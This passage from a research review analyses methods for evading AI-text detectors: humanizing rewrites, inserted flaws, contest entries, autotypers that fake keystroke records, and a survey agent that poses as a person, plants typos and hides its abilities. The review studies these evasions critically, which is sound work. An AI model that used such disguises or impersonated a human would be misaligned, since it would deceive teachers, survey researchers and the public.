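The method's average AUROC across seven datasets and five models was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for average log probability and 0.60 for Binoculars. Without the division, peak height scored only 0.60, whereas mean entropy alone scored 0.81, so much of the method's success seems to come from AI text having lower entropy overall. The method did badly on biomedical answers, with an AUROC of 0.56, because human text full of technical terms fluctuates much as AI text does.

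These results suggest that the usual advice to write more "burstily" is too simple. Making AI text fluctuate more would bring it closer to human writing on SpecDetect's measure, but larger swings in entropy would make it less like human writing on Wang, Rushing and colleagues' measure.

### Less human and less detectable

Crude edits can make AI text score as more human on a statistical measure while making the writing worse. Luo and colleagues examined AI texts to which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had added typing errors and unnatural grammar. They also examined gentler edits meant to bring AI text closer to ordinary human usage. The table gives the share of 300 pairs in which the edited version scored as more human than the original.

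| Edit | Average log probability | SpecDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors added by GPT-4 | 97% | 88% |
| Errors added by Llama 2 | 73% | 71% |
| Gentle edits to sentences | 83% | 77% |
| Gentle edits to single words | 73% | 68% |

GPT-4's errors worked better than the gentle edits, even though Luo and colleagues consider the result less natural. They describe such text as "less human" yet "less detectable", since any unlikely token, even a mistake, affects the scores. But the percentages show only the direction of each change, not how many texts would have passed as human at a fixed threshold. Luo and colleagues also seem to have judged naturalness by the kind of edit rather than by readers' ratings.

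Luo and colleagues found that the share of tokens changed was only weakly correlated with the change in a detector's score. The highest average correlation for any detector was 0.13. A small edit of the right kind could change the score more than a complete rewrite.

### Light and heavy rewriting

Baidya and colleagues tested the effect of using a language model to make AI text less polished. They took 200 ChatGPT answers from one dataset and 200 Mistral-7B answers from another. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first rewrote each answer lightly, with instructions to vary sentence length, use an informal tone and avoid formulaic structure. It then rewrote the result heavily, removing features such as numbered lists and formal transitions and adding conversational imperfections.

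Five classifiers, all trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored each version against the same 200 human texts from that dataset. The AUROCs were:

| Classifier | ChatGPT text: original | Light | Heavy | Mistral text: original | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
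| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was DistilBERT on ChatGPT text, where AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951 and the share of texts flagged fell from 99.5% to 89.5%. Baidya and colleagues nevertheless write that the texts became easier to detect "without exception". Some of the nine increases are small enough to be chance, such as RoBERTa's rise from 0.990 to 0.991. The increases are also not independent, because all five classifiers scored the same texts.

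Baidya and colleagues suggest that the small model added its own recognisable patterns to those already in the text. This is plausible, but they did not compare the results with texts the model rewrote without being told to sound human. They also reported only detector scores, so it is unclear whether the model varied its sentence lengths as instructed.

Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC below its starting value in eight of the ten comparisons, but much of the text remained detectable. Four of the five classifiers flagged between 87% and 91% of the heavily rewritten ChatGPT answers, and the fifth, DistilBERT, flagged 67.5%. These rates overstate how well the classifiers work, because some of them also gave human texts high scores. ELECTRA's average score for human answers in the ChatGPT dataset was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 at which it flags a text. DeBERTa could barely distinguish Mistral's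 answers from human ones even before the rewriting.

The experiment used old source models, English question-and-answer text and one very small rewriting model. A stronger model might follow the instructions better. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), the much larger Llama 3.3 70B revised its answers after feedback on how to make their sentence length, structure and vocabulary more human. Classifiers tested on the kind of text they were trained on were still 95% to 100% accurate. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, against the commercial detector Pangram. Asking Claude to write like a human and avoid the stylistic tells of AI prose raised its average AI score from 0.77 to 0.82, while the quality of Claude's work fell.

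By contrast, imitating a particular writer sharply lowered scores on another commercial detector, QuillBot's. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-written answers, giving it a writing sample from one of 55 named authors to imitate. The median score fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. Results varied by the author imitated, with every rewrite scoring 0% for ten of them and the mean staying above 50% for six others.

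Copying may explain part of the effect, since rewrites that reused more five-word sequences from the sample scored lower. It can't explain all of it, because rewrites with less than 5% reuse still averaged only 15.2%. Ameen and colleagues had no ordinary rewrites for comparison and did not check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The rewrites were also much longer than the originals. The results show that QuillBot's detector is vulnerable to a change of style, but not which part of the style matters.

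### Removing stock phrases

Some people tell a model to avoid patterns that suggest AI wrote the text, rather than adding irregularities. They put the advice in an instruction file, a text document that a chatbot or AI agent reads before writing. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It listed 24 patterns from a guide that volunteer Wikipedia editors had compiled to help find AI-written articles. Within about two days it had more than 1,600 stars on GitHub, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*.

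The patterns include inflated claims of importance, vague references to experts and a promotional tone. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) adds words such as "delve" and "pivotal" and a lack of concrete detail. A later version of the file, Chen's *Humanizer*, comes with an AI agent called Hermes, whose developers expanded the list to 34 patterns.

Removing a sign of AI writing is often ordinary editing, like cutting the stock phrase from the library passage. One of the file's examples shortens "has the ability to process" to "can process" without losing any meaning. Unlike a planted misspelling, this kind of edit doesn't falsely suggest that a person wrote the text.

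Before its list of patterns to remove, Chen's file also advises adding opinions, mixed feelings, varied rhythm and some "mess", including tangents and half-formed thoughts. This advice can conflict with the list. The file recommends mixing short, punchy sentences with longer ones, but dramatic fragments are among the patterns the Hermes developers added to the list. The file's model rewrite has two such fragments right after its first sentence, so an irregular rhythm can apparently become an AI habit too.

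Removing vague language can also introduce false information. In one example, a sentence citing unnamed experts' beliefs about a river becomes a statement about its fish, attributed to a 2019 survey. Neither the fish nor the survey appears in the original. An editor who had read the survey could make that change honestly, but a model that has only the original sentence would have to invent the details.

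Removing phrases typical of AI writing should make a text harder to spot for people who look for those phrases. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collected the reasons Wikipedia contributors gave for identifying writing as AI-generated. Many reasons cited words such as "significant" and "highlighting", while others concerned punctuation and bold type. However, the Wikipedia guide, as quoted in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025), warns that its list is not a ban on particular words and that humans wrote some of the text with these features.

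The effect on detectors probably depends on how they work. Baidya and colleagues' classifier uses more than 60 stylistic features. The frequency of 16 stock phrases and the density of connecting words were among the most informative, so removing those phrases and words would directly affect its score. A neural classifier trained on whole texts can draw on many other patterns outside any such list. There seem to be no published tests of Chen's file against a commercial detector.

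## Hesitations, digressions and slips in reasoning

Some people add hesitations, digressions and slips in reasoning to AI-written text, even when its spelling is perfect, because these flaws suggest a person thinking while writing. They might insert an "um", a remark about the weather or a claim that contradicts the previous paragraph. Turing's imagined machine gave a wrong sum for a similar reason, and Google's phone assistant Duplex said "um" aloud.

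The table sorts these flaws into six kinds, with invented examples. The last column is a judgement based on how detectors work, since hardly anyone seems to have tested each kind separately.

| Flaw | Example | Signal it might disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Filler or hedge | "Libraries are, um, useful, I think." | Predictability of a few words; counts of informal words |
| Self-correction | "It opens at nine, no, half past nine." | Predictability at the point of correction |
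| Repetition | "I like it because it's quiet, and it's quiet there." | Average predictability, which rises |
| Digression | "The library lends laptops. My bus was late again." | Variation in perplexity between sentences |
| Contradiction | "The library never closes. On Sundays it closes at five." | How well the earlier text predicts the next words |
| Conclusion that does not follow | "The library bought more books, so the town must be safer." | Predictability of the few words that state the conclusion |

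A common hedge probably changes perplexity less than a misspelling does. People write "I could be wrong, but" so often that a language model can predict most of the phrase from its first words. Suppose its six tokens, including the comma, have probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Adding the phrase to a 120-token text with an average log probability of −0.80 would raise the perplexity by about 2%, whereas a misspelling might raise it by about 5%.

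Repetition, by contrast, lowers perplexity. The tokens in a 12-token sentence that echoes an earlier one might have an average log probability of −0.2, and adding that sentence would lower the perplexity of the whole text by about 5%. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI would then score the text as more likely to be AI-written.

Digressions may have more effect on detectors that examine context, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, because a sentence about a late bus is hard to predict from three paragraphs about libraries. A contradiction is subtler, because both halves can be fluent and on topic, and only a word or two may look unlikely.

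Unlike a misspelling, a contradiction or false conclusion makes an argument wrong, and a student who adds one may lose marks. Language models also contradict themselves without being asked to, so such a slip is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

### The Voight-Kampff contests

Much of the public evidence on these flaws comes from the annual Voight-Kampff contest, run jointly by two academic workshops. Teams at PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics, build detectors, while teams at ELOQUENT, which evaluates language models, produce AI-written texts meant to fool the detectors.

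The contest began in 2024 with 30 detectors and 4 entries designed to evade detection, according to Webis (2024), a research group involved in PAN. Each detector received one human text and one AI text and had to decide which was which. This was easier than the organisers expected, so in 2025 they gave the detectors one text at a time.

Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe the 2025 contest. It had four steps:

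1. The organisers chose 22 human texts, including two scam letters, part of the Maastricht Treaty, a piece of fan fiction and a Wikipedia article on saffron.
2. ChatGPT summarised the content, genre and tone of each text.
3. The evading teams used language models to write new texts of about 500 words from the summaries.
4. The detectors, from 24 teams, gave each text a score between 0 for human and 1 for AI, with exactly 0.5 meaning undecided.

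Five teams submitted ten entries. Creo and colleagues entered their four methods, all based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In *Literal Re-translation as a Method for AI Text Disguise and Detection Evasion*, Vachharajani (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write in Hindi and then translate the text literally into English. Vachharajani kept the English grammatical in one version and asked for imperfections in the other.

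*JUNLP_SS at Eloquent Lab 2025* (Saha, Das and Das, 2025) describes adding fillers and expressions of doubt to text from GPT-2. In *The Distinctive Data Centric Approach for the Voight Kampff Task*, Gunti (2025) trained Llama 3 further on about 19,000 human texts, mostly news articles. The remaining entry, from team Moa, appears to be by M. Hoveyda, whose contest paper is about prompting models for "naturally imperfect text".

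The official ranking uses C@1, a version of accuracy that gives a detector partial credit for each text it marks as undecided. The credit roughly equals the detector's accuracy on the other texts. A detector that is right about 12 texts, wrong about 8 and undecided about 2 scores about 0.60, compared with 0.55 for plain accuracy. The table shows 1 − C@1, averaged over the detectors, so higher values mean better evasion.

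| Disguise | Model | 1 − C@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation from Hindi, with imperfections | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.626 |
| Imitation of non-native English | Qwen3-8B | 0.618 |
| Fillers, doubts and exclamations | GPT-2 | 0.477 |
| Homoglyphs and typing errors | Qwen3-8B | 0.436 |
| Literal translation from Hindi, with correct grammar | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.280 |
| Further training on human texts (two versions) | Llama 3 | 0.222 and 0.177 |
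| "Naturally imperfect" text (apparently) | Not stated | 0.178 |
| Simulated stray thoughts | Qwen3-8B | 0.142 |
| Invented personas | Qwen3-8B | 0.083 |

The top two entries are practically tied, since they differ by 0.008, or less than a fifth of one text out of 22. On average, the detectors classified about 85% of the human texts as human, compared with about 62% of the texts in the best entry.

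Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all the false positives to two human texts, the treaty and an introduction to language models. Those two can't account for all of them, because two texts out of 22 would produce a false-positive rate of at most 9%, and the actual rate was 15%. One detector flagged almost every human text in the whole contest, which must account for some of the difference.

The organisers did not score the quality of the entries, so a text could do well even if it failed at its task. For one text in Vachharajani's grammatical version, Claude was supposed to write a scam letter from a lawyer, but it wrote a reply to the lawyer instead, calling the proposal illegal and refusing to take part.

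### Stray thoughts and invented personas

Creo and colleagues report higher evasion scores than the official ranking does. Their headline figures average several measures of detector performance, including the AUROC, which cannot be calculated for an entry that contains only AI texts. The arithmetic shows that the averages count the missing AUROC as a complete failure by the detectors. This adds 0.2 to the evasion score, and the other measures determine the remaining four-fifths.

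The organisers also corrected a scoring error that affected an earlier draft of their overview. The teams' papers probably use the uncorrected results, as the last two columns suggest.

| Method | Reported average | Average without AUROC | Reported 1 − C@1 | Official 1 − C@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native English | 0.642 | 0.552 | 0.627 | 0.618 |
| Homoglyphs and typing errors | 0.521 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.436 |
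| Stray thoughts | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.358 | 0.142 |
| Invented personas | 0.367 | 0.209 | 0.269 | 0.083 |

The order stays the same, but stray thoughts and personas look much less effective in the official results. Creo and colleagues also write that their methods did 10 to 17 times better than ordinary AI text, which scored 0.037. GPT-3.5 got that score in the 2024 contest, which used different detectors and texts and gave the detectors an easier task, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well the disguises work.

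Creo and colleagues conclude that adding noise works better than imitating human thought. Their stray-thought method, "ADHD Writing", is a weak test of that conclusion. The model invents a writer, writes a text interrupted by that writer's private thoughts, and then deletes the thoughts. Each thought is supposed to influence the next sentence. In the paper's example, a thought about cleaning a room leads to the phrase "a cleaner understanding".

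Creo and colleagues tested the detectors on fluent prose that contained some unusual associations but not the interruptions themselves, so the result reveals little about how the detectors would respond to a visible digression. They also did not compare the texts with writing by people who have ADHD.

Creo and colleagues suggest that detectors perform poorly on artificial noise but have learned to recognise AI text written to sound authentic. They describe the stray-thought and persona texts as "genuinely human-like" but report no judgements from readers. A simpler explanation is that these two methods left most of the model's usual sentence construction unchanged. By contrast, imitating non-native English changes the grammar throughout a text, and homoglyphs change the tokens.

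An invented biography may affect what a model writes about more than how it writes. Ameen and colleagues found that giving a model a real author's writing sample sharply lowered the scores from QuillBot's detector, which fits this idea. But the comparison is loose because the models, detectors and texts all differed.

The contest also had no entry with unmodified text from Qwen3-8B, so it is impossible to tell whether stray thoughts and personas helped a little, did nothing or made detection easier. Creo and colleagues see promise in the stray-thought method because a revision raised its 1 − C@1 from 0.186 to 0.358. But the official figure for the revised version is 0.142, so the corrected scores may show no improvement.

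### Asking for imperfection

Vachharajani measures success with the complement of the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between a detector's score and the right answer. Lower values mean better evasion. If a detector gives an AI text a score of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 and the result is 0.99. A score of 0.3 gives 0.51, and a detector that always answered 0.5 would get 0.75.

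The request for imperfections reduced this figure from 0.722 to 0.425, so the detectors often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The change in the official ranking was similarly large, with 1 − C@1 rising from 0.280 to 0.626. Vachharajani attributes the difference to the instruction to be imperfect rather than to the translation.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the second version also added instructions to vary sentences more, repeat ideas, use awkward idioms, use different vocabulary from the summary and include flaws typical of the genre, such as fillers in a podcast. Any of these could have contributed. Both versions went through Hindi, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the imperfections without translation.

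Other entries give some reason to think that the combination mattered:

- Translation with imperfect English scored 0.626, and the non-native English of Creo and colleagues, which also involved translation, scored 0.618.
- Translation with correct English scored 0.280.
- The entry that apparently asked for natural imperfection scored 0.178.

The last entry's weaker-than-expected result suggests that asking for imperfection is not enough by itself, but this comparison is only tentative because the entries used different models and instructions.

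A test by the web agency Opace also suggests that general requests achieve little. Asking models to write like a human lowered the detection rate from 96.6% to 94.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the detector read only the first 512 words of each document. This is weak evidence, because Opace was testing its own detector at a threshold that the product doesn't use.

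Vachharajani's printed samples contain few of the flaws in the classification above. Most of the flaws in the imperfect scam letters are in grammar and idiom, such as missing articles, the phrase "Time is very less" and a dead family that "became heavenly". Such English suits a scam letter better than, say, an encyclopedia article. The letters repeat their requests for secrecy, but they have no fillers, self-corrections or digressions.

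### Fillers and accidental bad reasoning

The entry by Saha and colleagues comes closest to testing hesitation. Their program inserts fillers, expressions of doubt, exclamations and irregular punctuation at random. The detectors missed about 47% of the resulting texts, which put the entry third in the official ranking.

This result does not show that hesitation helps text evade detection, because Saha and colleagues did not enter the same texts without the additions. GPT-2 is also much older than the 14 models the organisers used to create new AI texts for the contest, so detectors trained mainly on recent models may have missed its writing even without hesitations.

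The submitted texts may not have contained the fillers. According to the published procedure, about half of all sentences should end with an expression of doubt, but none of the 14 sentences in the printed sample does. If the procedure had worked as published, that would happen about once in 16,000 samples. Saha and colleagues may have printed a text from before that step, or the program may not have worked as described.

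The sample does contain an apparently unplanned contradiction. Its first six sentences copy the summary of a scam letter, in which the sender asks for the recipient's personal and banking details. GPT-2's continuation then describes the sender as "not interested in any further details". Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations sometimes made the texts less coherent, but this contradiction came from GPT-2 itself.

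Gunti's entry is a rough test of bad reasoning, although Gunti did not add the errors deliberately. The trained model tended to repeat its input and reason poorly. Given the summary of a scam letter, it discussed the letter instead of writing it, suggesting that the message might contain malware, belong to a pyramid scheme or be a reply to a job inquiry.

The detectors missed only about 17% of the texts from one version of the model and 21% from the other, so repetition and confused reasoning evidently did not hide most of them. Without coherent texts for comparison, it is unclear whether these flaws had any effect.

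Gunti had expected a better result. Seven of the 22 texts had a perplexity above 40 when scored with GPT-2, and Gunti took this as a sign that about a third would pass as human. The guess had some basis, since Baidya and colleagues found a similar median perplexity for human answers, but most of the contest's detectors did not measure perplexity. Gunti also treats the detectors' fairly high scores as a success, although those scores mean the detectors usually recognised the texts.

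### Other disguises in the 2025 contest

The PAN organisers made some disguised texts of their own by telling GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 to write like a seven-year-old, use unusual word order or begin every sentence with alliteration. They also added a list of random words to some of the instructions. Writing like a child fooled the detectors in most cases, and unusual word order had a moderate effect. Alliteration and the random words made no significant difference.

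The childlike texts worked even better against the ten highest-ranked detectors than against the full group. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that the better detectors had adapted too closely to their training examples. A child's style differs from an ordinary chatbot's in vocabulary, sentence structure and content, so this result doesn't show which difference matters.

Dominik Macko's detector is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained partly on texts with homoglyphs. On average across the groups of test texts, it missed 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. Automatic paraphrasing, which often left the text badly damaged, was the only one of the organisers' disguises that affected it. It also did well on the texts from the evading teams, whereas most detectors did noticeably worse on them.

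The organisers also included essays by people who had tried to hide their writing style. The detectors still classified these essays as human-written. The writers were not imitating AI, and most wrote before chatbots were common. Their essays suggest that a person can write in an unfamiliar style without picking up the features that lead detectors to flag text as AI.

In a separate part of the contest, classifiers sorted texts into six kinds of human and AI collaboration. One group consisted of 25,234 AI-written texts that a model had then humanised. The best classifier labelled 68% of these correctly, but mistook 24% for human texts that a model had polished and only 2% for purely human writing.

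The same classifier correctly labelled only 2% of the texts that a model had written and a person had edited. It misclassified 39% of them as AI-polished human writing and 17% as purely human writing. These results are weak evidence that adding flaws by hand helps text evade detection, because the training data contained few such texts and most of the editors were experts trying to improve the writing.

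### The 2026 contest

In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announced another Voight-Kampff contest and a new watermarking contest. In the new contest, teams add watermarks to existing texts and try to detect them after unknown programs have altered the wording.

According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the organisers told models to imitate particular human authors in the AI texts for the main contest. They also planned to include models and disguises that the detector teams had not seen. Using real authors should test imitation better than the invented personas of 2025 did, because each model has an actual style to copy.

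PAN asked for the detectors by 7 May 2026, and ELOQUENT scheduled its workshop for September in Jena, Germany. In March, PAN's page had no ranking yet.

### An experiment that would isolate these flaws

It is hard to find any published experiment that adds hesitations or logical slips to AI text and changes nothing else. A useful one would need:

- **Matched texts.** Several current models and a group of people would write about the same subjects.
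- **One flaw at a time.** An editor would add a single kind of flaw at a fixed rate, such as three per 500 words, and leave the rest alone.
- **Harmless additions for comparison.** A text with a digression would have a counterpart with an equally long sentence on the subject. A text with a contradiction would have one with a changed detail that agrees with everything else.
- **Flawed human texts.** The editor would add the same flaws to the human writing, much as Shill and Nandi did with misspellings and homoglyphs.
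- **Fixed thresholds.** The researchers would set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human texts before testing any altered ones.

The harmless additions matter because extra words can change a detector's score even if they contain no flaw.

The experiment would also need far more texts than the contest's 22. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 90% to 85%, researchers would need about 700 texts in each condition. Fewer could be enough if they tested the same texts with and without the flaw.

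Readers would have to judge the texts too, because a digression that evades a detector is still a poor disguise if nobody finds it believable. Contradictions and false conclusions would probably change detectors' scores the least, since they need few unlikely words, but they would do the most damage to the text's content.

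## Faked pauses and corrections in the typing record

Planting typing errors in a finished essay doesn't hide that the whole essay was pasted in at once. Some teachers therefore look at process evidence, which means records of how a text was produced, such as keystrokes and version history. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, argue that detectors limited to the finished text make too many mistakes and lead to disputed accusations. Even a watermark shows only that a model was involved, not whether a student pasted a whole essay or worked through a few suggestions.

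### Version histories and keystroke logs

A version history is a series of timestamped copies of a document. Comparing them shows what the writer added or deleted over time. If 1,000 words suddenly appear at 11:59 pm, a teacher may suspect that they came from a chatbot, according to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Grammarly, best known for its spelling and grammar checker, offers a tool called Authorship that analyses this history for signs of AI use.

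A keystroke log typically records the time of each key press and release, including backspaces. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that software has to collect this data during the writing because it can't be extracted from a finished essay. Thibault works for Cursive Technology, which makes logging tools.

A rough typing record is enough to detect a large paste. Davalos and Zhang analysed 1,447 sessions in which crowdworkers wrote stories and essays and could accept short suggestions from GPT-3. They had no real examples of people pasting a whole AI essay, so they simulated 400 such sessions. In each, 90% to 98% of the text arrived in one to three blocks, followed by light editing. The largest burst of new text was typically 1,477 characters in the simulated sessions and about 170 to 240 in the real ones.

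Davalos and Zhang's classifier mistook only one of the 1,447 real sessions for wholesale pasting. On the simulated sessions, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, was 0.998 out of 1. They acknowledge that this success is partly built in, because large pastes defined the simulated behaviour. The real sessions were also short tasks, in which people had little reason to paste in their own drafts.

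The classifier was much worse at recognising sessions with little or no AI help (F1 of 0.61), because it confused them with sessions that had more. Writers kept 93% of the AI-written characters they accepted, so a document can contain a lot of AI prose and still have an ordinary-looking history. Davalos and Zhang consider this acceptable, because many teachers allow some AI help.

### How composing differs from copying

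A student can avoid pasting an AI-written essay by typing it out from a second screen. The text then grows steadily, and only the details of the typing might reveal the copying.

People composing text tend to pause before a sentence or a word, while they decide what comes next. People copying text pause more often in the middle of words or just after them, perhaps because they are looking back at the source. Writers also go back to insert or delete material, whereas copyists mostly work straight through. One measure of this revision is the length of the final text divided by the number of characters typed. Someone who types 2,500 characters to produce a 2,000-character essay scores 0.8, while a careful copyist scores close to 1.

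Davalos and Zhang report that earlier research used features like these to separate composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. But people who transcribe essays for an experiment have no reason to disguise the copying, so a determined cheat might be harder to catch.

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, tested a harder case. Participants first answered questions themselves. One group of 34 then typed out answers from ChatGPT, while another group of 90 reworded AI text as they typed. Two classifiers based on hand-picked features had F1 scores of about 0.76 on the reworded text, and a neural network called TypeNet scored 0.87.

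F1 scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 when the writers and texts were new to the system. If half the samples are AI-assisted, flagging every sample gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.64 is very poor.

Condrey (2026) argues in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that keystroke timing can show that a person typed a text but not that the same person composed it. Condrey's main measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes divided by their mean. It averaged 0.99 both in 34 sessions where people transcribed AI-written essays and in 13,000 sessions where people composed freely.

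This result and the 99% accuracy reported for transcribed essays concern different evidence, though they seem to conflict. Condrey's measure does not include where pauses fall or what the writer went back to change. Two people can type equally unevenly even if one pauses to think and the other to find their place on the page.

### What an autotyper imitates

An autotyper is a program that types prepared text into a document slowly, with pauses and corrections, as if a person were composing it. The document then grows at a believable speed, so it passes the simplest check of its version history. The Next Web's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection was never the point* describes programs that spread the text over hours and fake typos, deletions and edits.

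Faked corrections are another kind of deliberate flaw, but they don't appear in the finished essay. A program might type "usefull", stop, delete the last letter and carry on, which looks just like a person's slip in the typing record.

Larger revisions are probably harder to fake. Suppose a student writes that the library opens at nine, discovers that it opens at ten, goes back two paragraphs to correct the time and then changes a later sentence that depended on it. The edits are far apart but made for the same reason. Condrey suggests that future systems should check whether a document's revisions make sense together. The measures used by Condrey and by Davalos and Zhang don't check this or track how far back a writer moves to make a change.

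No published tests seem to compare commercial autotypers with real writers in a word processor, so nobody outside the companies knows how often the tools succeed. Research on forged typing gives some idea. Condrey found that artificial typing rhythms fooled five classifiers at least 99.8% of the time, although the same classifiers perfectly separated people from crude automated typing. An important limitation is that those classifiers had not been trained on forgeries. Forged keystrokes also weakened Mehta and colleagues' feature-based detectors, but adding forged examples to the training data made the detectors more robust.

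### Westwood's survey agent

Online surveys have a similar problem, because researchers often pay people they never meet to answer questions. Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025).

One part of the agent reads the survey page and enters the answers, and the other, OpenAI's o4-mini model in the main experiments, decides what to answer. Each run starts with a persona that has an age, gender, race, education, income, political party and home state. The model also receives its earlier answers, which helps keep the persona consistent. For example, an 88-year-old persona reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because the children were grown.

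The part that enters the answers imitates a person at a computer. It pauses as if reading, for a time suited to the persona's education, moves the mouse, and types each answer key by key, with typos and corrections.

The answers contain deliberate flaws too. One persona who had not finished high school supported climate regulation "so kids dont get sick from polution". Personas with the least education misspelled words more than three times as often as those with a college degree. The agent also hid abilities that would look suspicious. It declined 97.7% of the time when asked to do things that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution or writing FORTRAN code.

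Westwood then tested the agent on attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. A check might tell the respondent to choose a particular answer, or ask about a passage they have just read. Westwood gave 20 checks to each of 300 personas, for 6,000 trials in total. The agent made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks.

That pass rate measures only the quality of the answers. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the experiments directly, without imitating reading, mouse movements or keystrokes. Westwood also demonstrated the complete system on Qualtrics, a common survey platform.

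Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on attention checks. Westwood estimates that a completed survey costs the agent's operator about $0.05, while a typical survey pays $1.50. Seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign averaged about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. That calculation assumes the fake respondents could join the survey panels and be selected.

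Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think this assumption leaves out most of the difficulty, because completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, but this is only partly true. Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, and withheld the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't test how convincing the original program's typing is.

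PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected this reply. One of the five people who signed the reply works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise Prolific.

### Typing checks in online surveys

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested a program that flagged unusually fast or regular typing, answers with too few keystrokes, and suspicious patterns of pasting. They compared this check with 11 others and found five that worked well. The table gives some of the results.

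| Respondents | Flagged by the typing check | Flagged by any of the five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 211 people, in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Three commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Six agents designed without knowledge of the survey | 100% | 100% |
| One agent designed with full knowledge of the checks | 0% | 0% (four checks only) |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Amazon's MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

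The typing check produced no false positives among 211 people, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. The in-person volunteers also worked with research assistants present, whereas people at home may paste text or look up answers. Some of those flagged on the platforms were therefore probably human.

The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money from surveys. Teachers can take little comfort from this, because a student needs only one essay and may be happy to spend six dollars and leave a computer running overnight.

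Agents with human help were sometimes harder to catch. When a person assisted OpenAI's Atlas, the typing check flagged 63% of the responses, though Zhang and colleagues suspect a flaw in the survey's design lowered this figure.

AI agents do not seem to be common on most survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool. However, Zhang and colleagues' independent figures also put Prolific near the bottom and MTurk at the top.

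A check designed to catch AI agents may miss human participants who get a reply from a chatbot and type it out themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may only have copied the question, but an obvious reason to do that is to give it to a chatbot.

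### Objections to process evidence

Many honest writers have typing records that look suspicious. Davalos and Zhang mention people who draft in another program, dictate, resume work they did offline or paste in a teacher's template. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students paste in an AI-written essay and another 50 paste in an essay they wrote in a different program. A perfect detector of pasting would flag all 100, and half would be innocent. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag should lead to a conversation about the record and never count as proof of misconduct.

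Keystroke logging is also a form of surveillance. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to identify one person among 1,000, so a log collected to check authorship could also identify the writer elsewhere. Davalos and Zhang favour less detailed records, such as how much text was added every 45 seconds, without the text itself. These reveal less about the student but are less useful for catching someone who retypes an AI essay or uses an autotyper.

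Strict typing conditions can exclude people who need help with writing. Mehta and colleagues assume that students using their system cannot paste or use autocomplete, and they required their 90 paraphrasers to turn off autocorrect, grammar tools and browser extensions. A dyslexic student may depend on such tools, and a student who dictates produces few keystrokes. Pauses and bursts also differ between people writing in their first and second languages.

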